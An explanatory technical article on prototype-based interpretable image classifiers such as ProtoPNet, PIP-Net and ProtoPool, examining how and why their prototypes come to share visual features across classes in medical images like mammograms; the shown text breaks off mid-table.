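# Shared visual features across classes in prototype-based medical image classifiers

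## How a prototype network classifies a medical image

A prototype network classifies an image by how similar its parts are to example patches from its training images, an approach known in the literature as "this looks like that". Given a mammogram, it outputs a diagnosis and explains it with pairs of pictures, each showing a region of the patient's breast beside a patch from an earlier patient's scan. Each patch represents a prototype, which is a pattern the network has learned in its internal features.

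An explanation of this kind supports a diagnosis only if the pattern in the patch is specific to that diagnosis. If a patch from a malignant mass shows a bright, round outline that many benign masses also have, a radiologist learns little from the match, even if it is accurate. A shared feature is a pattern that occurs in images of two or more classes but that the model still uses as evidence. Whether a network learns shared features depends on how it compares patches and on what its training rewards.

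Most later work builds on ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) described in *This Looks Like That*, published at the NeurIPS conference in 2019. They likened it to a radiologist comparing a suspected tumour with typical tumour images, but they tested it only on photographs of birds and cars. Other groups applied it to medicine.

### One mammogram through ProtoPNet

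Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024) trained ProtoPNet on public mammogram collections. Their paper, *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*, shows the model's output for one test case, a malignant tumour in a right breast, which can serve as the example here.

The first stage is an ordinary convolutional network, called the backbone. It turns the image into an H × W × D feature map, which is a grid of H by W cells with D numbers in each cell. The D numbers in one cell form a latent patch, which describes one area of the image as a point in the latent space. Chen and colleagues used bird photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, which gave a 7 × 7 grid, and D was 128, 256 or 512. Pathak and colleagues resized their mammograms to 1536 × 768 pixels. The same 32-fold reduction in height and width would give a 48 × 24 grid, or 1,152 latent patches.

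Each prototype is also a list of D numbers, so it lies in the same space as the patches. ProtoPNet's prototypes are class-assigned, meaning each belongs to one class and is supposed to count as evidence for it. On CBIS-DDSM, the collection with the most detailed annotations, Pathak and colleagues used 400 prototypes. Every class gets an equal number, so 200 were benign and 200 malignant.

The network now measures the squared distance d² between every prototype and every latent patch, and converts it into a similarity:

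similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. If ε = 0.0001, for example, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.1 scores 2.4, a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69, and a squared distance of 10 scores about 0.1. The score falls steeply close to the prototype and levels off further out. It never reaches zero, so a prototype that matches nothing in the breast still adds a little to the total.

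This gives a map of 1,152 similarities for each prototype. The network uses only the largest as the prototype's similarity score for the image, so the score doesn't depend on how often a pattern occurs or where in the breast it is. The map can still be displayed to show users where the best match was.

For each class, the last layer multiplies each of the 400 scores by a weight and adds the results. At the start of training, a prototype has weight 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. For example, a simplified network might have two prototypes each for malignant and benign, with the malignant pair scoring 4 and 1 and the benign pair 2 and 0.5. With these initial weights, the malignant total is 5 − 0.5 × 2.5 = 3.75, and the benign total is 2.5 − 0.5 × 5 = 0. A softmax, the standard function for turning totals into probabilities, then gives malignant a probability of about 98%.

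The network correctly classified the real case as malignant. One of the prototypes that contributed most lay on the tumour, but others fell on black background and edges.

### How training produces the prototypes

The network learns its prototypes during training, using only a label for each whole image, with no tumours marked. Chen and colleagues divided training into three stages, which can be repeated in a cycle.

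In the first stage the last layer stays fixed at 1 and −0.5, while gradient descent adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together. The quantity to minimise is

cross-entropy + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for wrong or unconfident classifications, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the other two terms matter. The cluster loss is

Clst = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ min_z ‖z − pⱼ‖²

where i runs over the n training images, j over the prototypes of image i's own class, and z over the latent patches of image i. For each image one finds the single closest pair of patch and own-class prototype, and the loss is the average of those squared distances. Minimising it gives every malignant image at least one patch near at least one malignant prototype.

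The separation loss has the same form with the sign reversed:

Sep = −(1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ min_z ‖z − pⱼ‖²

except that j now runs over the prototypes of all the other classes. Because of the minus sign, minimising it pushes the patches of a benign image away from the nearest malignant prototype. Chen and colleagues expected this term to keep prototypes specific to their class. If a malignant prototype stood for something that benign images also contain, those benign images would match it strongly, and training would pay twice: in the separation loss, and in cross-entropy through the −0.5 weight. Both penalties act on distances in latent space.

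Up to this point a prototype is just a point in that space, with no picture attached. The second stage, projection, supplies one. It replaces each prototype by the nearest latent patch from any training image of the same class:

pⱼ ← the z that minimises ‖z − pⱼ‖, over all latent patches z from images of pⱼ's class

After projection, a malignant prototype is identical to one patch of one malignant training image, so the network can display that patch to show what the prototype represents. Projection moves the prototypes, which might damage the classifier. Chen and colleagues proved that the prediction for a correctly classified image stays the same if the moves are small enough, the image's two highest class totals are at least 2m′ · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)) apart, and a few other conditions hold. Here m′ is the number of prototypes per class and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that limits the moves.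 The logarithm is never below 0.69, so the required gap is at least 14 with ten prototypes per class, as in the bird model, and at least 277 with 200 per class. The theorem therefore gives little assurance for a mammogram model of that size, and one has to check accuracy directly after projection.

The third stage refits only the last layer, minimising cross-entropy plus a penalty on the absolute size of the weights between prototypes and classes other than their own. This is meant to shrink those weights from −0.5 to about zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "malignant, because it does not look benign". If the refit in the toy example set those weights to exactly zero and left the others at 1, the totals would become 5 and 2.5, and the probability of malignancy would drop from 98% to 92%.

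Accounts of ProtoPNet differ on whether its final weights can be negative. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on these networks, describes the weights as constrained to be positive. The original paper uses only the penalty, which can leave some weights negative. It evidently did so on mammograms, where Pathak and colleagues counted an average of 84 prototypes per image with a negative contribution.

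Pruning is an optional last step. Chen and colleagues noticed that when the training patches nearest to a prototype came from a mixture of classes, the prototype usually showed background. Such prototypes can be removed automatically.

### PIP-Net, a different construction

Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) objected in *PIP-Net* that ProtoPNet's training groups features from images of the same class even when those features look different. They give the example of cartoons labelled "happy" whenever they contain a sun or a dog. ProtoPNet could achieve a low training loss with a single prototype for both, even though no human would call a sun and a dog the same thing.

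PIP-Net (Patch-based Intuitive Prototypes Network) uses the D channels of its feature map as prototypes, rather than storing separate prototype vectors and computing distances to them. At each location, a softmax across the channels turns the D numbers into shares that add up to 1. Training pushes the largest share towards 1 and the rest towards 0, so each patch matches about one prototype. The network then takes each channel's maximum over all locations, which gives every prototype a presence score between 0 and 1.

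The class score is a plain sum. In the notation of *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which ran PIP-Net with 768 prototypes on chest X-rays, the score of class c is

ℓ_c = Σₖ w_{c,k} · sₖ, with every weight w_{c,k} ≥ 0

where sₖ is the presence score of prototype k. Most of the weights end at exactly zero. What remains works like a paper scoring sheet: each finding that is present adds its points to a diagnosis, and nothing subtracts any. If no relevant prototype is present, all classes score close to zero, and the user can read that as the model abstaining.

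Training has two stages. The first uses no labels. The trainer makes two altered versions of each image, for example with different colours or a slight rotation, and the alignment loss

L_A = −(1/HW) Σ log(z′ · z″)

compares the two versions z′ and z″ of each patch across the H × W locations. It reaches zero when both versions fall entirely to the same single prototype. One lazy way to achieve that would be to assign every patch of every image to one channel, so Nauta and colleagues added a second term, the tanh loss, which rises when a prototype appears nowhere in a batch of images. The second stage adds the labels and a classification loss, which sets the weights and also adjusts the prototypes. During this stage the network passes each class score through log(score² + 1), a function that makes large weights pay off less and so drives the unneeded ones to zero.

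PIP-Net has no separation loss and does not assign prototypes to classes in advance. A prototype counts as evidence for every class to which it has a positive weight, which may be more than one.

### What the clinician sees

Both designs offer two kinds of explanation. The local kind explains the classification of a single image. In ProtoPNet, it is a table with one row per prototype. Each row shows the best-matching region of the new image, the prototype's training patch, the similarity score, the weight, and the product of the score and weight. These products add up to the class total. In Chen and colleagues' example of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.499 for similarity to a prototypical woodpecker head, and the wing scored 4.392 for similarity to a prototypical wing.

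To mark the region, ProtoPNet enlarges the coarse similarity map to the size of the image and draws a box around the pixels above a cut-off. Chen and colleagues kept the top 5% of pixels, which would be about 59,000 on a full mammogram. Pathak and colleagues instead kept the top 0.1%, or roughly 1,200. The box therefore depends on the chosen cut-off as well as the model.

The global explanation covers the whole model: every prototype, usually with the ten training patches that match it best, and its weights to the classes. A clinician could in principle go through it once before using the system, like reading the instructions to a scoring sheet. With ProtoPNet's 400 mammogram prototypes, nearly all of them active in every image, this is a lot of reading, and in practice Pathak and colleagues displayed the top three per class. PIP-Net's explanations are much shorter. Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues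 (2023), in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, trained it on four collections and reported both sizes:

| Images | Accuracy | Prototypes in the model | Prototypes found in an average image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, benign or malignant | 94.1% | 119 | 13.8 |
| Bone X-rays, normal or abnormal | 82.1% | 75 | 7.6 |
| Hip X-rays, fracture or none | 94.0% | 99 | 7.4 |
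| Ankle X-rays, fracture or none | 77.3% | 29 | 2.5 |

The skin figure makes the model look slightly better than it is, because 88% of the test images were benign and a classifier that always answered "benign" would get those right.

### Medical use and current standing

Researchers have tried prototype networks on mammograms, skin lesions, X-rays of bones and chests, microscope slides of tissue, and brain MRI. *PIPNet3D* (2024) applied a three-dimensional PIP-Net to MRI scans for Alzheimer's disease.

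Prototype networks seem only slightly less accurate than conventional ones. Pathak and colleagues compared them by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one. On the Chinese collection CMMD, ProtoPNet reached 83% and PIP-Net 81%, while three conventional networks reached 83 to 84%. On CBIS-DDSM, ProtoPNet reached 77% and PIP-Net 75%, while the conventional networks reached 76 to 80%.

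Even so, these models have not displaced ordinary networks with an explanation added afterwards. Elhadri and colleagues, who searched the literature in January 2026, found that they were not yet widely adopted. The number of papers in their corpus rose until 2023 and fell in each of the next two years, though part of the fall may come from how they selected papers. *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey since extended to work from 2025, reports steady growth for self-explaining models in general, with nearly half of the papers on medical images. The two old designs remain the reference points. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) covers three models: ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and ProtoPool, a variant of ProtoPNet in which classes share a pool of prototypes.

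### Why researchers call these models interpretable by design

In a prototype network, the explanation consists of the same numbers that produced the diagnosis, which is why *Part-Prototype Models in Medical Imaging* (De Santi, Piparo and colleagues, 2024) calls such explanations faithful. The usual explanation for a medical classifier is a heatmap, which a second procedure draws over the image after the classifier has been trained. The heatmap is a guess at what the classifier did, and it can be wrong.

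Elhadri and colleagues break the claim into three parts: the last layer is a simple sum that anyone can check, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful, representative parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the first two, but the third has to be tested on each trained model because the backbone that turns pixels into latent patches is still an ordinary deep network. A high similarity score shows that two latent patches are close together, but not whether this is due to shape, brightness or texture, or whether patches from the other class are just as close.

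## What it means for two classes to share a visual feature

A shared feature has to occur in more than one class, and the model has to use it as evidence. The first condition is easy to meet in medicine. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (Carloni, 2025) averages more than 86,000 chest X-rays pixel by pixel, and the result still looks like a chest X-ray, with a spine, two dark lungs and clavicles. Clavicles appear in patients with and without pneumonia, but they count as a shared feature only if some prototype responds to them and has a non-zero weight for at least one class.

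How much a pattern tells a doctor depends on how often it occurs in each class, which one can express as a likelihood ratio:

ratio = (share of malignant images with the pattern) / (share of benign images with the pattern)

As an invented example, suppose 40% of malignant masses and 4% of benign ones have a spiculated margin, meaning one with spikes radiating outwards. The sign is 10 times as common in malignant masses, so seeing it raises a 50% suspicion of cancer to 91%. If a bright, round outline occurs in 30% of malignant and 25% of benign masses, it is only 1.2 times as common in malignant ones, and seeing it raises the suspicion to just 55%. Both patterns occur in both classes, so both can be shared features, but the outline does little to distinguish the classes.

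In a prototype network, sharing can take three forms:

- The design allows one prototype to count for several classes. This is a shared prototype, and PIP-Net permits it.
- Two prototypes assigned to different classes show the same visible pattern. These are look-alike prototypes.
- A prototype assigned to one class responds strongly to images of another class, whether or not the other class has a similar prototype of its own.

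Pathak and colleagues saw look-alikes in one case, judging by eye. ProtoPNet matched similar prototypes for both the benign and the malignant class in the malignant mammogram described earlier.

A prototype's response to the wrong class is harder to define, because ProtoPNet's similarity scores never reach zero. For a picture of a clay-coloured sparrow, Chen and colleagues report a score of 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. Whether 1.447 is high depends on how the Brewer's prototype scores on pictures of Brewer's sparrows. A prototype can reasonably be said to respond to another class when its scores on that class overlap substantially with its scores on its own class.

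### Merging prototypes after training: ProtoPShare

Some researchers want classes to share prototypes. In *ProtoPShare*, Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020) criticized ProtoPNet for two reasons. First, with ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species, a user has 2,000 patches to understand, many of them repetitive. Henslow's sparrow and Lincoln's sparrow, for example, each have their own prototype for an eye. Second, training pushes prototypes of different classes apart, so two that mean the same thing can end up far from each other in latent space. The researchers thought this could make predictions unstable.

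ProtoPShare starts from a fully trained ProtoPNet and looks for pairs to merge. It ignores latent distance and compares how two prototypes p and q score across all the training images x:

similarity(p, q) = 1 / Σₓ (g(x, p) − g(x, q))²

Here g(x, p) is the similarity score of prototype p in image x. If p scores 4, 1 and 2 on three images and q scores 3.8, 1.1 and 2, the squared differences sum to 0.05 and the similarity between p and q is 20. A prototype scoring 1, 4 and 2 would have a similarity to p of only 0.06. The method deletes one prototype from each of the most similar few per cent of pairs and adds its weights to those of the other, which then counts for both classes. It then refits the last layer and repeats the process. In one case it combined eighteen prototypes from seventeen species into one for "a belly brighter than the wings".

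Those eighteen are also good evidence that ProtoPNet learns prototypes that look alike, at least on birds. Rymarczyk and colleagues showed 57 people two pairs of prototypes at a time, one chosen by the new measure and one by latent distance, and asked which pair was more consistent. Of 285 answers, 195 favoured the new measure and 61 favoured latent distance. So prototypes that are close in latent space are often not the ones people find most alike.

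Because g takes the best match anywhere in the image, prototypes for two different features get similar scores if the features always occur together. This weakness matters more for medical images than for images of birds. If irregular masses usually had spiculated margins, ProtoPShare might merge a shape prototype with a margin prototype.

Merging also reduces accuracy somewhat. With one standard backbone, ProtoPShare reached 74.7% on birds after merging reduced its prototypes from 2,000 to 400. That beat a ProtoPNet trained with 400 from the start (72.6%), but a later comparison by the same group lists ProtoPNet at 79.5% with 1,655 prototypes. A theorem shows that merging leaves confident predictions unchanged if the merged prototypes lie close together in latent space, but ProtoPShare is designed to also merge prototypes that are far apart.

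### Learning who shares what: ProtoPool

The group's next model, ProtoPool, learns during training which prototypes classes share. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, argued that separate prototypes per class make little sense when many visual features occur in many classes. In their illustration, the prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler, both mostly yellow, share four prototypes for yellow feathers, and each has three of its own.

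ProtoPool has one common pool, with 202 prototypes for the birds, and gives every class ten slots to fill from it. A slot is a list of 202 probabilities, one per prototype, and its score is the average of all the prototypes' scores weighted by those probabilities. At the start each probability is about 0.005, so a slot is a blend of everything. Training then has to turn the blend into a choice. It does so with the Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces the list q by

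yᵢ = exp((qᵢ + ηᵢ)/τ) / Σₘ exp((qₘ + ηₘ)/τ)

where the η are random noise and τ is a temperature. The noise lets a slot try different prototypes early on. As τ falls, the largest entry approaches 1 and the rest approach 0, until the slot contains one prototype. Nothing prevents another class from choosing the same one.

Using the same prototype twice within a class would waste a slot, so a further loss term sums the cosine similarity between every pair of the class's slots. This term is zero only if no prototype fills two slots. Without it, accuracy on bird classification fell from 85.5% to 82.4%.

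Rymarczyk and colleagues report that, across 196 car models, each prototype is used for 2.73 classes on average and some are used for more than thirty. This average is puzzling because, with 195 prototypes and ten slots per class, each prototype would be used for about ten classes if every slot were filled. Either most slots stayed empty or the researchers counted differently.

Sharing also changes projection, because ProtoPool may take a prototype's patch from any class that uses the prototype. In a medical version, a patch from a breast image labelled benign could therefore illustrate a prototype that counts towards malignancy.

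Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *ProtoMask* that prototypes shared across classes can represent more general characteristics, but warn that they can also become more complex. They kept each prototype specific to one class to make the pictures easier to interpret.

The argument about birds also doesn't fully apply to tumours. Yellow feathers help identify a bird among 200 species even if a dozen species have them, because they rule out most of the others. But when there are only two classes, a prototype with equal weights for both adds the same amount to both class scores, so it doesn't change the predicted probabilities.

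### Problems that look similar

Duplicates are prototypes of one class that show the same thing. They make the explanation repetitive, but the pattern may still be an excellent sign of that class. Pathak and colleagues found three prototypes in one model that all showed irregular, spiculated masses. Their uniqueness score divides the number of distinct kinds of finding by the number of prototypes that land on a lesion, regardless of class, so it doesn't distinguish duplicates from look-alikes in different classes. Loss terms against duplicates don't help with look-alikes because they apply only within a class. ProtoPool's term compares slots of the same class, and Meinert and colleagues penalise closeness only between prototypes of one class.

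Black image borders occur in every class, so a prototype for them with a non-zero weight technically fits the definition of a shared feature. It's still better to treat background prototypes separately, because a radiologist can see at once that a black corner is not a finding, whereas a smooth, round mass looks like a good reason for a classification.

ProtoPNet's pruning step does not make this distinction, because it checks only whether a prototype's nearest patches come from a mixture of classes. Rymarczyk and colleagues examined the pruned prototypes and concluded that around 30% showed significant parts of the object. Carloni used the same step on a ProtoPNet for breast masses to remove both background and "generic regions". His images were already cropped to the lesion, so some of the removed prototypes may well have shown shared features of the masses themselves, although he doesn't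 break them down by type.

An impure prototype mixes several findings, while a shared feature is one finding that occurs in several classes. A model can have either problem without the other. One prototype in Pathak and colleagues' study matched mostly irregular, spiculated masses but also some clusters of calcium deposits. This prototype is impure, but it is still good evidence of cancer if both findings are mostly malignant in the data. Conversely, a prototype whose ten best-matching patches all show oval masses with a sharp margin is pure, but it would be useless as evidence if half of those masses were malignant.

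A shortcut is a medically irrelevant feature that predicts the label, so its likelihood ratio in the training data is far from 1. It differs in both respects from the typical harmful shared feature, which is medically relevant and has a ratio close to 1. Carloni generated images that most strongly activate an ordinary network's output for "llama", and they contained the wire fences common in photos of llamas. Fences also appeared in the images for "zebra". A fence can therefore be a shortcut when distinguishing zoo animals from other things, but a shared feature when distinguishing llamas from zebras.

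Whether two classes share a feature also depends on the data. Before training his breast model, Carloni removed images with artefacts such as annotation marks and white bands. In the training set, these artefacts appeared in images of 8% of benign and 9% of malignant masses, so artefacts as a whole did not help predict the label. In the test set, they appeared in 25% of benign and 11% of malignant masses. A model trained on data like the test set could have learned to associate artefacts with benign masses.

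**Overlapping class averages.** Few-shot "prototypical networks" use "prototype" to mean the average of the feature vectors of a handful of whole images from one class, and they show no patches. In *Chaos-Enhanced Prototypical Networks for Few-Shot Medical Image Classification*, Sai, Kartheek and colleagues (2026) built such averages from five MRI scans for each of four classes: glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour and no tumour. The glioma average overlapped heavily with those of neighbouring classes, mainly meningioma, and the model recognised about 26% of gliomas. Adding small, chaotic disturbances to the example vectors during training raised this to 49%.

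The authors attribute the remaining errors to the scans, because the two tumours can have nearly identical texture on MRI without a contrast agent. This is plausible, but their results suggest that it is only part of the explanation. The improved model missed 51 of 100 gliomas. The precision and recall reported for each class imply that the model classified between 19 and 29 of those as "no tumour", and only 22 to 32 as meningioma. Recall also nearly doubled on the same kind of scan, so the scans can't have caused all of the earlier errors.

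Two classes don't necessarily share a feature just because their averages overlap. If half the images of class A lie at +1 on some scale, the other half at −1, and all the images of class B at 0, both classes average 0, but no image of A resembles any image of B on that scale.

### Hard cases

An oval mass can be benign or malignant, so the oval outline is a shared feature if a prototype relies on it. That alone is not a flaw in the model, since radiologists also use many signs that occur in both classes. If 30% of malignant and 60% of benign masses were oval, seeing an oval outline would lower the probability of malignancy from 50% to 33%. The outline would then be reasonable evidence for "benign" and poor evidence for "malignant".

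A yes-or-no check of whether a prototype belongs to the right class doesn't measure how strongly the finding is associated with that class. For kinds of finding that occur in both classes, Pathak and colleagues check whether the prototype's highest weight goes to the class in which the finding is more common. This check treats a finding that is malignant 51% of the time the same as one that is malignant 99% of the time.

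Some signs are informative only in combination. Suppose an oval outline means little by itself, but an oval mass with a blurred margin is suspicious. A single prototype could represent the combination, since one latent patch can encode both shape and margin. That prototype might be quite specific to cancer even though its most obvious property, the oval, is not. A user who notices only the oval would wrongly conclude that the model relies on a shared feature. If the outline and margin have separate prototypes, the last layer adds their scores, so the outline counts for the same amount whatever the margin looks like, and the oval patch is in fact weak evidence.

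Wrong labels can make a pattern appear shared when it isn't. Carloni had 528 training masses per class. If five "malignant" ones were actually benign, a typically benign pattern would appear in about 1% of the malignant class. It makes sense to judge sharing by correctly labelled images and to ignore such low rates. The error can still do damage because projection uses a single patch, which could come from a mislabelled benign mass and become a malignant prototype.

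Correct labels can cause a related problem when they apply to the whole image. A breast with cancer may also contain a harmless cyst, which then appears in an image labeled "malignant" even though it is not a sign of malignancy.

### When sharing is a fault

Sharing is a fault when the display presents a pattern as evidence for one class even though the pattern barely distinguishes that class from the alternatives. For example, a bird model can properly show yellow feathers as a feature of two warbler species that both have them. If it shows the feathers as the reason for choosing one species over the other, the explanation is wrong, even if another prototype led the model to the right choice.

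For a mammogram model, the relevant alternative is nearly always the other diagnosis. A malignant prototype with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 is therefore misleading if the screen labels it only "malignant". It would be harmless if the screen also showed that 30% of malignant and 25% of benign masses look like this.

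## Why training does not remove shared features

ProtoPNet's training should in theory prevent misleading prototypes of this kind, because both the separation loss and the −0.5 weight penalise a malignant prototype that benign images match. Chen and colleagues found that in bird images, the patches nearest to a prototype mostly came from the prototype's own species, which suggests that these penalties help.

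That check covers only the nearest patches, though. The ten patches nearest to a prototype for one gull's feet could all come from the right species, while patches showing another gull species' feet are only slightly farther away.

Results on other photographs are less reassuring. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) describes a ProtoPNet whose "snowmobile" prototypes could almost be mistaken for aeroplanes, except for the last, which shows snow. When a test image was rotated by 25°, one of its closest prototypes was a background patch from a different class.

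### What the separation loss measures

The separation loss acts on distances in latent space and takes no account of what people can see. Suppose a patch from a benign mass lies at a squared distance of 0.20 from a benign prototype and 0.25 from a malignant one, and both prototypes show a round mass with a bright outline. With ε = 0.0001, the similarity scores are

benign: log(1.20 / 0.2001) = 1.791

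malignant: log(1.25 / 0.2501) = 1.609

With the initial weights of 1 and −0.5, the class totals are

benign: 1.791 − 0.5 × 1.609 = 0.987

malignant: 1.609 − 0.5 × 1.791 = 0.713

The totals differ by about 0.27, which gives benign a probability of about 57%. This prediction is correct, and the separation loss has kept the patch further from the malignant prototype than from the benign one. But a radiologist might see no difference between the two displayed patches.

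The 0.05 gap between the squared distances could come from fine texture, the scanner's contrast settings or tissue outside the displayed box. Tissue outside the box can affect the distance because a latent patch in a deep network usually depends on a larger area of the image than its own cell. Closeness in latent space is also a poor guide to what people find similar, a problem that *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) examines in detail.

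*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) shows the test images from other bird species that scored highest for one prototype. These images confirm that the prototype depends more on hue than on shape. Anyone who thought the patch represented a shape would misjudge which other species share the feature. Schlinge and colleagues likewise found that ProtoPNet's prototypes mainly captured low-level image characteristics rather than meaningful parts of objects. Simple patterns of colour or brightness are more likely to recur in several classes than a whole, recognisable part of an object.

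The penalty can also be small. *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a model built from two ProtoPNets. The more conventional one follows earlier prototype networks in weighting the cluster loss by 0.8 and the separation loss by only 0.08. With these weights, doubling the squared distance between the benign patch above and the malignant prototype, from 0.25 to 0.50, would lower the separation term by 0.02. Reducing the patch's squared distance from its own prototype from 0.20 to 0.175 would lower the cluster term by the same amount.

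For each image, the separation loss applies only to the nearest prototype from another class. In the mammogram model with 200 malignant prototypes, the loss separates a benign image from only one of them at a time, even if several others match it almost as well.

Unequal class sizes weaken the push further. Only malignant images push against benign prototypes, and if 88% of the training images are benign, only 12% of the terms in the average come from malignant images. Schlinge and colleagues corrected for unequal classes in the classification loss but not in the cluster and separation losses. Benign prototypes in such a model should therefore be less specific, though this is an inference from the formula, not a measured result.

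### How little difference accuracy requires

Cross-entropy penalizes shared features more strongly than the separation loss does. In the example, doubling the distance to the malignant prototype would raise the benign probability from 57% to 74%. That would reduce cross-entropy by 0.26, which is 13 times the reduction in the separation term.

But this incentive fades once the network classifies an image confidently. The cross-entropy gradient on the class totals is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. Suppose the network has 20 pairs of look-alike prototypes, each with the same small gap as in the example. The gaps add up to about 5.5, and p rises to 99.6%. The gradient on each pair is now about a hundredth of what it was, although the two patches in every pair still look the same.

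A few very specific prototypes could have the same effect. If a prototype for spiculated margins is already enough to classify most malignant cases correctly, improving a second prototype that shows a round outline would do little to reduce the training loss.

Some prototype networks spread their decisions over many prototypes. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) trained several of these networks on birds, kept only the most active prototypes for each image and counted how often the decision stayed the same. ProtoPool made the same decision for only 12% of images with its top ten prototypes, and for 39% with 100 of its 202. This may be because ProtoPool's strongest matches are often patterns that many species share, so the choice between species depends on weaker matches. ProtoPNet needed relatively few prototypes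 to reach its original decisions, so accumulated small differences may matter less there, at least on birds.

In tests by Davoodi and colleagues, ProtoPNet classified at least 70% of the photographs correctly, but people judged that only about 40% of its prototypes showed the same thing as the regions they matched. One possible reason is that ProtoPNet can classify an image correctly if the correct class's prototype is closer to the image than the other prototypes are, even if it isn't close.

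ProtoPNet's formula shows how this can happen. A patch at squared distances of 8 and 10 from the prototypes of two classes resembles neither. Its similarity scores are 0.118 and 0.095, and with the initial weights the nearer class gets a probability of 50.8%. If that class is the true one, the prediction counts as correct when measuring accuracy.

Using fewer prototypes shortens explanations, but Elhadri and colleagues note that while a very small number is easier to read, a larger number lets the model learn more meaningful prototypes. The cluster loss may be one reason. If the malignant class has only one prototype, the loss pulls that prototype toward some patch in every malignant image. Malignant masses vary a lot, so the patterns they all share are likely to be general ones that also appear in benign images.

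*Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025) reports an extreme case with handwritten digits. A network with four prototypes learned to distinguish zeros from all other digits with 99.83% accuracy. One prototype looked like a clear zero but counted against that class. When the researchers converted its weights into shares for the two classes, 66% went to "others". The twelve test images closest to this prototype were all well-formed zeros, and the network still classified all of them correctly.

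Unlike ProtoPNet, this network has prototypes that represent whole images, has no separation loss, and learns freely which class each prototype supports. ProtoPNet therefore might not make the same mistake, but the result shows that even near-perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee that a prototype's picture matches its class.

In a related experiment on all ten digits, the researchers replaced the learned prototypes with random ones and kept those fixed during training. Accuracy was about the same, evidently because the rest of the network adapted to whatever prototypes it was given.

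### What projection doesn't check

Projection takes each prototype's picture only from the prototype's own class. Suppose the malignant patch nearest to a malignant prototype lies at a squared distance of 0.03, and the nearest benign patch lies at 0.02. The benign patch is a slightly closer match, but the model displays the malignant one. The caption "malignant" is true of the patient the patch came from, even though the pattern occurs in both classes.

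If every image has one label, projection also can't assign the same patch to prototypes of different classes. It can assign the same patch to two prototypes of the same class. *This Looks Like That, Because ...* reports 63 identical pairs among the 9,000 same-class pairs in a bird model. A search for exact copies would therefore find some duplicates within classes but would miss prototypes that look alike across classes, however common those were.

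Image-level labels make this problem worse, because any patch in a malignant image can become a malignant prototype. At the resolution Pathak and colleagues used, a mammogram has about 1,152 latent patches. If a tumour covered 20 of them, more than 98% of the patches would show something else, mostly normal tissue or black background.

The cluster loss can even favour normal tissue. It rewards patterns that occur in every image of a class, and ordinary tissue is more consistent in this respect than tumours are. Consider two invented models, using the weights of 0.8 and 0.08 again:

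- In the first, each class has a prototype for ordinary tissue that matches some patch in every image almost perfectly. All the relevant distances are close to 0, so the cluster and separation terms add up to about 0.
- In the second, the prototypes show real differences between the masses. The average squared distance is 0.30 to the nearest prototype of the correct class and 1.00 to the nearest prototype of the other class. The two terms add up to 0.8 × 0.30 − 0.08 × 1.00 = 0.16.

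Training minimises the loss, so these two terms alone would favour the first model. Cross-entropy penalises that model, because two prototypes that match every image equally well do not help classify anything. But a mixture of the two models may satisfy all three terms. One tissue prototype per class keeps the cluster loss low, and the remaining prototypes do the classifying.

Cropping images to the lesion, as Carloni did with breast masses, removes most of the normal tissue but leaves patterns that benign and malignant masses share.

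### Moving prototypes of different classes together

Wang and colleagues deliberately trained prototypes of different classes to be close to each other. Their model, ST-ProtoPNet, uses an idea from the support vector machine, an older classifier that draws a boundary between classes using the training examples nearest to it. These examples, called support vectors, are hard to classify. ProtoPNet's losses instead tend to place prototypes far from the boundary, where images are easy to classify.

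ST-ProtoPNet has two branches on one backbone. The support branch learns prototypes near the boundary, the trivial branch learns prototypes far from it, and the model adds their class totals. Each prototype is a vector of length 1, so the dot product p · q of two prototypes is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. For the support branch, Wang and colleagues defined the closeness loss

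ℓ_cls = Σ min p · q

where the sum runs over all pairs of classes, and the minimum over all pairs of prototypes with one from each class. Despite its name, training makes this quantity as large as possible. For each pair of bird species, it finds the two prototypes that are least alike and makes them more alike. The trivial branch does the reverse: it finds the two most similar prototypes and pushes them apart.

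The support branch still has a separation loss, with a weight of 0.48 instead of 0.08. The two losses can coexist because the separation loss acts between image patches and prototypes, while the closeness loss acts between prototypes. For example, if a benign prototype lies at 0 on a line and a malignant one at 0.1, with the benign patches at −0.5 and the malignant ones at 0.6, every patch is closer to the prototype of its own class, although the prototypes almost coincide.

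Wang and colleagues measured the average cosine distance (1 minus the dot product) between prototypes of different bird species. With one standard backbone (VGG19), the distance was 0.73 in the support branch and 1.00 in the trivial branch. The support prototypes were therefore closer together, but far from identical on average.

The displayed patches may be further apart than that. The latent patches nearest to the support prototypes had an average distance of 0.93, so projecting the prototypes onto these patches may undo much of the closeness. On the line above, projection would move the two prototypes from 0 and 0.1 to −0.5 and 0.6.

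The effect on accuracy was small but mostly positive. The following results are for uncropped photographs, with one backbone for the birds and another for the dogs:

| Training | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
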